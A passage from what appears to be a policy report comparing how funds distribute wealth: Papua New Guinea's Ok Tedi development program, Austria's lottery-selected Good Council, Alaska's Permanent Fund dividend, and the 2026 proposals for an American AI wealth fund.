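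The Program was still involved in politics, even though the government was kept out of it. Morauta returned to parliament in 2017 while he was still the Program's chair. That year the Program approved budgets for two new schemes. One would pay the school fees of every student enrolled in Western Province, which is about as close to rule-based distribution as a grant can get. The other would match money that the province's four members of parliament put into jointly approved projects. Matching their money was a sensible way to work with elected politicians, but it would also let them take credit for more projects while the Program was fighting the government in court. After the 2019 judgment, all four called on the government to let the Program get on with its work. They had good reasons to do so even without the matching money, since their constituents needed the services.

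### Where the money is now

The Program spent nothing on projects in 2015 and 2016. It started again in 2017, with fewer projects and more experienced partners to run them, and spent about $234 million over the next seven years.

The *Independent Review* (2026), which the Program commissioned from the risk consultancy Kroll, values the Long Term Fund at about $2 billion. The fund's investments earned almost 12% a year between 2023 and 2025. In 2025 the Program had provisional income of $263.1 million and expenses of $57.5 million, so it spent less than 3% of its wealth. An American foundation of that size would have to distribute about $100 million a year.

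No rule obliges the Program to spend more. The one-third share for current projects applied to dividends from the mine, which stopped when the government cancelled the shares. Under the remaining rules, investment income pays for running costs and the Program's existing commitments, and the rest goes back into the Long Term Fund. The Program generally cannot spend the fund's capital until the mine closes, and it was still open in 2026. Saving more now should allow larger grants later, but some of the people who lost their gardens to the mine's waste may not live to benefit. Wylie cites projections that the Program could sustain $100 million a year from 2030.

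The Program reports that its flying health teams reached more than 90,000 people in 2025, and that malaria cases in Western Province, where it pays for the whole malaria programme, fell by 76% from their 2022 level. But Kroll could not reliably assess the Program's impact. Its reviewers visited no projects, and the only Western Province residents they interviewed were two members of the Program's own Advisory Council.

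They found that the Program had followed its rules. Yet one of those rules requires a database of the people and groups with a stake in its work, and the Program had no formal one during the three years under review. Its auditors treated errors as material only above $30 million, more than half of what the Program spent in 2025. A member of its audit committee told Kroll this threshold was too high.

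### Whom the Program answers to

A fund can be independent of its donor but not of the state, or independent of both without being accountable to the people it is meant to help. The Program's founders protected its independence from the donor, its independence from the state and its accountability to very different degrees.

| | What protected it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the donor | BHP gave the shares away outright and never became a member | For ten years, BHP could appoint three directors |
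| Independence from the state | A Singapore company, savings abroad and detailed written contracts | Any way to stop parliament from cancelling the mine shares |
| Accountability to beneficiaries | Rules on what the money could pay for | A vote, a right to sue or a right to the annual reports |

The Program has been an independent distributor only since October 2012, despite what BHP said about its nominees. BHP must still consent to any change to the Program Rules, but this does not let it choose who gets the money.

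Independence from the state protected well over a billion dollars in savings, but not the mine or the projects. Villagers waited about three years for the Program to start new projects. They might have been better off if the government had taken the savings and spent them well, but given its record, there is little reason to expect that it would have.

Accountability to the villagers was always the weakest part of the design. BHP, the government and the Program's own members can go to court to make the Program follow its rules. Villagers cannot, so they must rely on the government to sue for them, and the government used its lawsuit to seek control for itself. The California health foundations also have boards separate from the companies that produced their money, but an elected attorney general oversees them.

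The founders' 2001 deal gave the communities affected by the mine the final say on whether it could keep operating, and they later voted unanimously to extend its life. The founders could also have let these communities elect two of the Program's directors or enforce its rules in court. Neither power would have given the government access to the savings, and directors who needed the communities' votes might have thought harder before spending $45 million on studies for a $10 billion power scheme.

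## Austria's Good Council: fifty residents give away an heiress's fortune

The villagers along the Ok Tedi never had a vote on the money that BHP left behind. In 2024, by contrast, the Austrian-German heiress Marlene Engelhorn let fifty residents of Austria, chosen by lottery, decide what to do with €25 million, the bulk of her inheritance. The group, called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, or Good Council for Redistribution, gave the money to 77 organisations, and Engelhorn could not veto any of its choices.

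### How the lottery worked

Austria's interior ministry supplied the names and addresses of 10,000 people aged 16 or over, drawn at random from the national register of residents. In January 2024 each received a letter inviting them to apply. Foresight, the Viennese research institute that ran the selection, expected about 5% to apply, but Haselmayer (2024) reports in *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats* that 1,424 (14.2%) signed up.

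University graduates were more than twice as common among these volunteers as in the Austrian population, and people who had left school at the minimum age were less than half as common. If Foresight had drawn fifty volunteers at random, the Council would probably have had about 18 graduates and four or five early school leavers. A council that matched the population would have had eight graduates and twelve early school leavers.

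Foresight therefore held a second lottery, using an algorithm that matched the group to the population while giving every volunteer as good a chance as possible. It balanced nine characteristics, including age, education, income, birthplace and whether people thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed. The Council had nine graduates and ten early school leavers. Eleven members were born abroad, and 12 of the 50 thought wealth was fairly distributed, the same share as in the country as a whole.

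Members received €1,200 per weekend, twelve times what Austria's official climate council had paid. Engelhorn also covered their travel, hotels, childcare and interpreters. The attendance payments came to at most €360,000 for all six weekends, on top of the €25 million. Nearly half the members said the money was one reason they took part. The payments seem a good use of money, because a panel that pays badly will mostly attract people who can afford to give up their weekends.

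### Six weekends in Salzburg

The Council met between March and June. Experts did much of the talking on the first two weekends, and one demonstration showed wealth as toilet paper. The members representing the poorest Austrians held a one-centimetre strip, while the rolls for the billionaires' share filled about three large travel bags.

The members then split into groups by field to research possible recipients and negotiate the amounts. Haselmayer and Schindler (2024), in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, surveyed the members and interviewed ten of them. In one group, two people were determined to fund a project that the others doubted, and after long discussions the group settled on a much smaller grant. One member complained that others had begun offering to support each other's proposals. Another said that her tired colleagues had approved whatever one dominant man suggested, though another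 member of that group remembered no dominant people.

Any committee that gives away money will have some of these problems. Of the 39 members who answered the final survey, 37 still thought the Council was a good or very good thing. But the Council commissioned this evaluation from the institute that had selected its members, and the 11 who did not answer may have been less happy.

### Who received the money

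The 77 organisations received an average of about €325,000 each, to be paid over several years, according to The News International's *Group of Austrians picks 77 charities for fortune of heiress*. An AFP report carried by Courthouse News lists their fields as the environment, education, integration, health, social issues and poverty. Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) counts 80 projects, presumably because some organisations had more than one.

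*Austrian heiress lets fifty citizens decide who will get her €25-million fortune* (Paternoster, 2024) mentions two recipients few Austrians would object to, a charity for homeless people and a nature conservation association. Other choices were more political. *Austrian heiress gives wealth to social, climate and left-wing groups* (TimesLIVE, 2024) noted several prominent left-wing recipients, and Kontrast.at reported that a sizeable part of the money went to groups campaigning for fairer taxes. Engelhorn has spent years campaigning for fairer taxes herself, which raises the question of how much of the decision was really the Council's.

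### What Engelhorn still decided

Engelhorn chose the sum, the date and the idea of using a panel. She commissioned the project team, led by Alexandra Wang, that ran the meetings. Rules set in advance excluded for-profit projects, political parties, and anything unconstitutional, hostile to life or inhumane. Longreads' *How to Give Away a Fortune* (2024) adds that the money could not go to private individuals. This prevented panel members from giving it to their friends, but also from sending cash to poor families.

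The choice of subject also mattered. Members had to discuss how Austria should distribute wealth and then use the €25 million to put their ideas into practice. The invitation stated that the richest 1% owned about half the country's wealth and that Austria did not tax inheritances. It also included the view that the rich had earned their money, but a panel asked to discuss inequality is more likely to fund tax campaigners than one asked to discuss, say, cancer.

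Her influence over the recipients ended there. The money was in a trust account before the first meeting, so she could not take it back if she disliked the result. She also had no power over the members, so the Council was an independent distributor. Random selection made it democratically accountable in at least one sense.

In *Über Reichtum berichten*, Theine, Verita and Gartiser (2025) examined 162 items in 26 German-language media outlets and found that the coverage often focused on Engelhorn herself, even though the panel chose the recipients. About a quarter of the items challenged the Council's case against extreme wealth, by criticising the project or defending the existing system. An AI company that set up a similar panel could not choose recipients to win goodwill, but it might still gain plenty of goodwill from the panel itself.

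### Can fifty people speak for a country?

Nobody elected the Council, and 86% of the people invited did not apply. Foresight balanced the Council on nine characteristics, which did not include party preference. Such balancing cannot remove every difference between people who apply and people who don't. *Representative Personalities* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024), which reports another Austrian experiment, found that people who accept a standard invitation to a citizens' assembly differ from the population in how far they feel in control of their own lives.

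A panel can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 60% of Austrians would rather fund hospitals than museums, a purely random panel of fifty would still have about a one in ten chance of lacking a majority for hospitals. This would be a serious flaw in a lawmaking body, but Engelhorn would otherwise have decided alone. Letting a panel that usually reflects public opinion decide is a clear improvement on leaving the decision to one heiress, or to nine people who sit on the boards of both a charity and the company it owns.

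The worry that experts and organisers can steer a panel is harder to dismiss. By the end, 97% of the members who answered every survey thought the distribution of wealth was unfair, up from about three quarters when they applied. But most of this change happened before the first weekend, so the talks cannot have caused most of it. Haselmayer and Schindler suggest that media coverage, or a wish to fit in, may explain it. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared members with volunteers who were not selected and with a sample of the population, and found that taking part substantially improved people's factual knowledge about wealth. Still, fewer than half the members who answered both surveys could place the richest 1%'s share of wealth in the right range afterwards.

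About 40% of the members at least partly wished they had heard different experts, and roughly one in ten thought the moderators sometimes pushed their own opinions. A panel on AI money would be easier to steer, because many of the people who understand AI best work for the developers or have taken their money. Letting the panel choose some of the speakers and the developers' critics choose others would help.

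A third objection is that the members answer to nobody once the panel disbands. They never have to defend their choices, and if a charity wastes its grant in the third year, they can do nothing about it. But disbanding also limits patronage. None of the 77 recipients has to flatter the fifty members in the hope of a second grant, and any of them can criticise Engelhorn without losing the first. It would be better to keep the panel temporary and have someone else check how recipients use the money, with the power to stop payments for fraud but not for disloyalty.

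Engelhorn herself believes charity is no substitute for tax. The Nation (2024) describes her as an heiress who had lost patience with the government for not taxing her wealth. Tax figures support her view. Austria raises 0.6% of its national income from taxes on wealth and property, compared with an average of 1.9% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Austria's economy is worth a little under €500 billion a year, so closing that gap would raise roughly €6 billion a year, about 240 times her gift. Some wealthy people would move or hide their money, but even half that amount would be far more than the Council could give away.

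A tax would also apply to heirs who don't want to share. But Engelhorn could not pass one herself, and waiting for one would have left her with the money. The better criticism is that schemes like hers might make taxes seem less necessary. That seems unlikely in her case, since the Council funded people who campaign for them. The concern is more realistic when a developer offers a citizens' panel while lobbying against a tax on its profits.

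### From €25 million to $10 billion a year

The Good Council gave away €500,000 per member, or about $536,000. If fifty people distributed the invented pledge of $10 billion, each would be responsible for $200 million a year. The table compares this with using many panels the size of the Good Council.

| | Good Council | One panel for $10 billion | Many panels of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 50 | About 18,700 |
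| Money per member | $536,000 | $200 million | $536,000 |
| Grants of the same average size | 77 | About 28,700 | 77 per panel |

If the members worked ten hours each weekend, or sixty hours in total, the Good Council had about 47 minutes for each grant, including time spent listening to experts. A single panel giving away $10 billion in grants of the same size would have less than eight seconds for each in the same number of hours. If it made only 77 grants, they would average $130 million each, which would suit large universities and hospitals much better than a local homeless shelter. Lobbying would also become a serious problem, because persuading one member could be worth more than Engelhorn's entire fortune.

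Using many panels would avoid this. The pledge would need about 373 of them every year, and paying their members at the Austrian rate would cost around $144 million, an affordable 1.4% of the money. But hundreds of panels working separately would fund some charities several times over and overlook others, and no panel could sensibly pay for a vaccine that costs $500 million to develop.

Regional panels would at least know their own areas. If the world had 373 of them, each would serve about 21 million people, so Austria would share one with its neighbours. But giving every panel the same budget would provide the same amount per person in Switzerland as in Chad, where the money would do far more good. Someone would have to give the poorer regions more, preferably by a published formula.

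A standing panel could learn from its mistakes and check on its earlier grants. The German city of Aachen has a permanent citizens' council, and Stadt Aachen's *Ständiger Aachener Bürger\*innerat* (2024) proposed that the elected city council continue it in an improved form after an outside evaluation. But lobbyists get to know the members of a standing panel, and recipients start to depend on them. Replacing half the members by lottery each year would reduce both problems while keeping some experienced members.

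For very large sums, the most practical arrangement is probably for a panel to set the priorities and professional staff to choose the grants. Fifty people could reasonably decide over six weekends that half the money should go to the poorest countries, or that medical research matters more than the arts. But the staff would have a lot of discretion, and if the developer hired them, the panel would have little real power. The panel should therefore appoint the head of staff and inspect a random sample of the 28,700 grants itself. If 5% of the grants broke the panel's rules, a sample of 100 would be more than 99% likely to include at least one of them.

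Instead of naming recipients, a panel could also choose a rule for distributing the money, such as equal payments to the world's poorest households. Choosing a rule takes no longer for $10 billion than for $10 million, so ordinary people could decide how to spend a huge sum. The pledge would have to leave out the Good Council's ban on giving money to individuals.

### Deciding is different from being consulted

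Most citizens' councils only make recommendations, which politicians can ignore. Germany's council on nutrition was one of these. An evaluation published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, found that nearly nine in ten people wanted politicians to take its recommendations into account. OpenAI's advisory commission had no binding power over the company either.

Donors can still use consultation to learn what people want, and it suits questions that a group cannot settle without specialist help. But the donor can accept the popular suggestions, drop the expensive ones and tell everyone that it listened. A developer that wants people to believe its panel has real power should hand over the money before the panel meets, as Engelhorn did.

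A survey is an even weaker form of consultation, since respondents need not hear evidence or persuade anyone, but it can reach many more countries. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with the Windfall Trust to ask 1,041 people in 64 countries how they would share the wealth from AI. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and let them vote on one another's ideas as well as answer questions. Two thirds of the respondents were under 35, and they were more urban and more active online than most people. The Project does not present the results as representative of any country, and the people most in need of the money were probably the least likely to take part.

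Respondents wanted a global AI wealth fund to have different managers at different stages. At the start, 52% preferred a small team of experts, but 69% preferred a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. When asked how to choose the council's members, 48% put expertise first, 34% preferred elections and only 11% wanted governments to appoint them. These answers don't support the Austrian method of choosing members by lottery, which ignores expertise. A lottery-chosen panel with expert staff might satisfy many of these people, but the survey did not test that combination.

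The survey also asked about general trust, which is not quite the same as trust to manage AI wealth. Of the respondents, 70% trusted public research institutions, the highest share, and 52% trusted small businesses. Only 27% trusted their government to do what is right, while 56% distrusted it. AI companies ranked somewhere in the middle. Corruption was the most common worry about a fund, named by 49%, and 32% named government interference.

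Some survey answers depended heavily on the question. When the survey asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. When it asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. Another possible explanation is that people expect a distant global fund to be better at sending money than at running a local school. Members of a fifty-person council could have asked the organisers to clarify what they meant.

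## Alaska's dividend and the 2026 proposals for an American AI wealth fund

People who don't trust governments to manage AI wealth might still accept a direct payment from one. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly share of the state's oil wealth since 1982, regardless of their politics, but since 2016 politicians have argued every year about how much to pay. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and President Trump all suggested giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but none settled how the government would divide the money.

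### How oil becomes an equal payment

In 1976, a year before oil began flowing through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment approved by voters. The first deposit was $734,000. By the end of 2025 the fund had grown to $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state-owned body that invests it.

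The constitution protects the investment profits much less than the principal. The profits go into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. Some of the reserve goes back into the principal to offset inflation, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Some also pays for public services and the dividend.

Under a formula in state law, Alaska adds up the income that its fund has realised over five years, takes 21% of the total, and sets aside half of that for dividends to residents. If the fund realises $4 billion a year, the five-year total is $20 billion, 21% of that is $4.2 billion, and half of that is $2.1 billion. If 600,000 people qualify, each gets $3,500, before the state deducts some costs. Using five years of income prevents one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

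To qualify, a person must have lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay indefinitely. Students, soldiers and some others can spend long periods away without losing the money. Children receive as much as adults. The state checks eligibility with ordinary records. People in prison for a felony lose that year's payment. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced a change that lets those whose convictions a court later overturned ask for the dividends they missed.

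The legislature originally planned to pay longer-term residents more. Under a 1980 law, each adult would have received $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Two recent arrivals sued. After the US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) for discriminating against newcomers, Alaska paid everyone $1,000.

### The governor's veto and the court case

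Alaska followed its formula until 2016. By then oil prices had collapsed, and the state, which has no income tax, had a budget deficit of more than $3 billion. Dividends under the formula would have totaled about $1.36 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of this, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The vetoed money stayed in the earnings reserve, where the state could later use it for schools, police and other services.

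Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two Republican former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State*, they argued that the law required the Permanent Fund Corporation to transfer the dividend money automatically, so the legislature did not need to approve the transfer and the governor could not veto it. The state replied that Alaska's constitution forbids lawmakers from earmarking revenue for particular purposes, so that each year's legislature can decide what the state needs most. The 1976 amendment had made an exception for royalties deposited in the fund, and the senators thought the exception also covered the fund's income.

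The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it. The formula is still in state law, but legislators can ignore it. The fund's designers had made the same kind of mistake as the founders of the Papua New Guinea fund, who locked in the rules on spending but not on appointing directors.

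### What Alaskans have received since

The dividend has been a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016, according to the Juneau Empire. In 2023 and 2024 Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the full formula amount, and legislators settled on much less.

| Year | Formula amount | Actual payment | Share of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,050 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2023 | About $3,900 | $1,312 | 34% |
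| 2024 | About $3,500 | $1,702 | 49% |
| 2026 | About $3,900 | $1,200 | 31% |

The 2024 and 2026 payments include extra money for energy bills. The formula amount for 2026 comes from *The Friday column* by Keithley (2026), who opposes the cuts and puts that year's total shortfall at about $1.8 billion. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature set the basic $1,000 in a bill. The 1982 payment was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought more than three times as much.

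For the 2024 payment, legislators split the fund's yearly transfer to the state treasury, with three quarters going to public services and one quarter to dividends. They had used the same split the year before, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). They could legally have split the money evenly or paid no dividend instead.

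Legislators have a budgetary reason to pay smaller dividends. Brooks (2025), in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, reports that the fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, while oil provides only about a third of state revenue. Paying the full formula dividend in 2024 would have left a deficit of about $1 billion with the planned spending on services.

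Cutting the dividend takes the same number of dollars from everyone, whatever their income. In 2026 the payment was about $2,700 a person below the formula amount, or $10,800 for a family of four. That is 22% of the income of a family earning $50,000 and 2% of the income of one earning $500,000. Matthew Berman, a professor at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Poor families may get some of the money back through better schools and health care, but an income tax could also pay for those and would take more from people with higher incomes.

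### Does the dividend win votes?

Brooks also reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The state holds elections in even years. The 2020 payment, $992, was smaller than the $1,114 paid in 2021, but the pattern holds from then on, with payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026.

This is weak evidence that politicians are using the dividend to win votes. If the same six amounts had come in a random order, they would have gone up in every even year and down in every odd one about 8% of the time. Some of the increases also have other explanations. Oil prices soared in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, which gave the state far more money to spend. The $200 for energy bills accounted for the whole increase in 2026, though legislators could presumably see that it would arrive a month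 before an election.

Voters seem to care about the dividend. Walker ended his re-election campaign in October 2018, two years after his veto. Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and make up for the earlier cuts, although the legislature has never agreed to the full amount.

Raising everyone's dividend before an election may be bad budgeting, but it isn't patronage, because a legislator has to pay her opponents' supporters the same amount as her own and cannot cut off a town that voted against her. With grants for local roads, she could direct money to her supporters and withhold it from that town.

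### Sanders's bill: Congress would divide the money

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious of the 2026 proposals in June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving the existing owners' stake.

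A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and vote at company meetings. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's approval, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the AI companies or work for one in the five years after leaving.

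These rules would protect the fund well from the companies but less well from politicians. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write all the lists. They would need three members from outside the party but could choose sympathetic ones. The seven terms would also begin at about the same time, and anyone who filled a vacancy would serve only the rest of the original term. One government could therefore replace the whole commission when the terms ran out, a problem that staggered terms would fix.

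The limits on removal may not hold either. In 2025 the US Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of other independent agencies with similar protection while they challenged their dismissals in court.

Congress, not the commission, would choose who gets the money. Under the U.S. Senate text, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. The money could fund direct payments and a decent standard of living for everyone, including health care, education and housing, "in such manner as Congress may provide". The bill does not set the split between payments and services, so Congress would face the same annual argument as Alaska's legislature.

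The 5% provision only gives Congress permission to spend. Congress would have to pass another law to release the money, and if its members could not agree, the public would receive nothing. The bill therefore falls short of the guarantee Sanders's office describes, that AI's economic benefits will improve everyone's lives. A real guarantee would work more like Social Security, the federal pension scheme, whose payments continue automatically unless Congress changes the law.

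### Is $1,000 a person realistic?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million people. But payments of that size would use the whole $350 billion, leaving nothing for health care, education or housing. If Congress copied Alaska's 2024 split and gave a quarter of the money to individuals, each would get about $256.

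The source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends. He admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The fund would own only half the shares, so for it to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends. Together, all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of America's largest listed firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

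A large American company typically pays out a little over 1% of its share price in dividends each year. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $246 a person. That amount might grow a lot if AI becomes as profitable as investors expect. But the fund's $7 trillion in shares might lose value as soon as the bill looked likely to pass, since investors would pay less for shares in companies where a public commission held half the votes.

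### OpenAI's 5% and the administration's ideas

OpenAI made its own proposal for a public wealth fund in April 2026. The company aimed to give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). According to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026), Sam Altman had pitched a government stake to officials before Sanders wrote his bill.

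By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported. It hoped that other AI companies would give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump Accounts, the federal savings scheme for children, or into another vehicle, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). It was therefore still undecided who would allocate the money.

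The sums would be much smaller than Sanders's. The Decoder reported that investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. A 5% stake would therefore be worth about $42.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $124 to each American. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the yearly payment would be only about $100.

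OpenAI would also be giving the shares to the government that regulates it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the offer became public days after Washington had delayed one of OpenAI's models. The two events may be unrelated, because the two sides had been discussing a stake for over a year. But a company that gives shares voluntarily can choose when to give them and negotiate the terms, while a company paying Sanders's tax could not.

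Anthropic has also supported the idea of public ownership. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes the company's suggestion of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". However, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund belongs to the company.

The Trump administration's plans are the vaguest. In June Trump told reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments. Trump's February 2025 order to plan a national wealth fund did not mention AI. His government has since bought stakes in several companies, including the chipmaker Intel. But no formal fund exists, and a president cannot create one by executive order, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Leddy quotes him in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important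 AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

| Proposal | Public stake | Who would divide the money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Congress, every year | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Undecided | In early talks in July, with no sign of a deal since |
| Trump administration | Undecided | Undecided | No AI fund appears to exist |

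Sanders's bill was never likely to pass a Republican Congress, as Roll Call noted when he introduced it. If it lapses, he would have to reintroduce it.

Unlike the proposed funds, Trump Accounts already exist, and their rules are clearer. Any American child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, and citizens born from 2025 to 2028 receive $1,000 from the government, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). Private donors can add money. In December 2025 the computer magnate Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to 25 million children in areas where the typical household earned less than $150,000. The Dells chose this rule but could not then favour one family over another.

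### Politicians can hand out favours too

*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the bill to Soviet control of industry, which it blames for "massive political corruption". The comparison goes too far. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion and owns over 2% of all European shares, and few people would call Norway corrupt. But Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders's would hold half of every large American AI company.

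The equal payments would be the hardest part of such a fund to abuse, though politicians could still take credit for them. In 2020 the Treasury printed Trump's name on the paper cheques it sent to households during the pandemic. Spending on services would give Congress more scope for favouritism, since members could steer clinics and housing towards their own districts. The commission could also use its votes for political ends, for example by pressing a company to build its next data centre in a state that the president needed to win.

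Sanders answers that the commission would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". It would have to publish its votes at each company at least quarterly. Members of Congress would have to vote on the spending in public. Rivals and reporters could then compare what each district received, and voters could remove members from office. People could also sue, as the newcomers to Alaska did when the legislature tried to pay them less.

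Alaska's record suggests that these checks work better against unequal treatment than against smaller payments. The courts stopped the state from favouring long-time residents, but they let the governor halve everybody's dividend. The published formula did not prevent the cut, but it let anyone see how much they had lost. Voters have had only mixed success. In a 1999 advisory referendum, 83% opposed using any of the fund's earnings left after dividends to help balance the budget. Legislators have used the fund's earnings for the budget every year since 2018.

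The 1999 vote shows how popular an equal dividend can become once people receive it, but an AI fund would have to win support before it paid anyone. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey distrusted their own governments, so they might prefer a government fund that paid everyone by formula to one that let politicians choose how to spend the money. But few of them can have been thinking of Sanders's bill when they answered.

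### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owns part of OpenAI may be reluctant to delay the company's next model. Axios raised this problem as soon as the 5% offer became public, and DeHaven argues that a regulator with a stake in AI companies cannot stay neutral. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies are attracted to a fund partly because it could protect them from regulation and competition.

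The US government already takes 21% of the companies' profits in tax, however. If it also owned 5% of the shares, it would have a claim on 5% of the remaining 79%, bringing its total share of profits to about 25%. Under Sanders's bill, which would give it 50% of the shares, its total would be 60.5%. OpenAI's offer would therefore change the Treasury's incentives only slightly, while Sanders's bill would change them a great deal.

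The effect on voters might matter more. If a new safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, a $1,000 payment would eventually fall to $900. A politician who supported the rule would have to explain the cut to every household in the country. People who had lost their wages to AI and relied on the payment might oppose the rule most strongly, even if they were also the most worried about AI.

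Sanders wants public ownership partly so that the government can be tougher on the companies. His commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, as well as keep the fund solvent. The directors it put on company boards could pursue these goals even when they conflicted with profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries that government directors would slow innovation and deprive people of new products, which is the opposite of Zuckerman's worry. Either worry could prove right, depending on who appointed the commission.

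Separating the money from the control would help. A fund could hold non-voting shares and pay out by formula, while a regulator with no role in the fund decided which models were safe. Voters would still have a reason to want the shares to rise, but the regulator's budget would not depend on the share price. Sanders would probably reject this, because he wants the public to be able to say no to the companies.

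### Nothing for people abroad

Sanders's bill opens with findings that include the claim that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". But the payments would go only to people in the United States. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would not get the $1,000 that an American who had written nothing would receive. OpenAI's idea and Trump Accounts also leave out foreigners.

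$350 billion would come to about $44 a person if it were divided among everyone in the world. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get $500, which would make far more difference to them than $1,000 would to most Americans. Elected politicians have less reason to send the money abroad, because foreigners cannot vote for them. A firm could name the world's poorest households as beneficiaries in advance without having to win an election.

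Other countries could set up similar funds, but most have no large AI company to take shares in. They could tax AI companies' local sales instead, though a poor country has few sales to tax and may worry that the companies will leave. Foreigners can still receive some benefit under public ownership. Norway, whose oil fund belongs to its citizens, gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid.

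Congress could write something similar into the fund's rules. If it reserved a tenth of the $350 billion for people in extreme poverty abroad, each of them would receive about $50 a year, and each American would get about $920 instead of $1,023. Members of Congress would still find that vote hard to defend at home, and a later Congress could repeal the provision.
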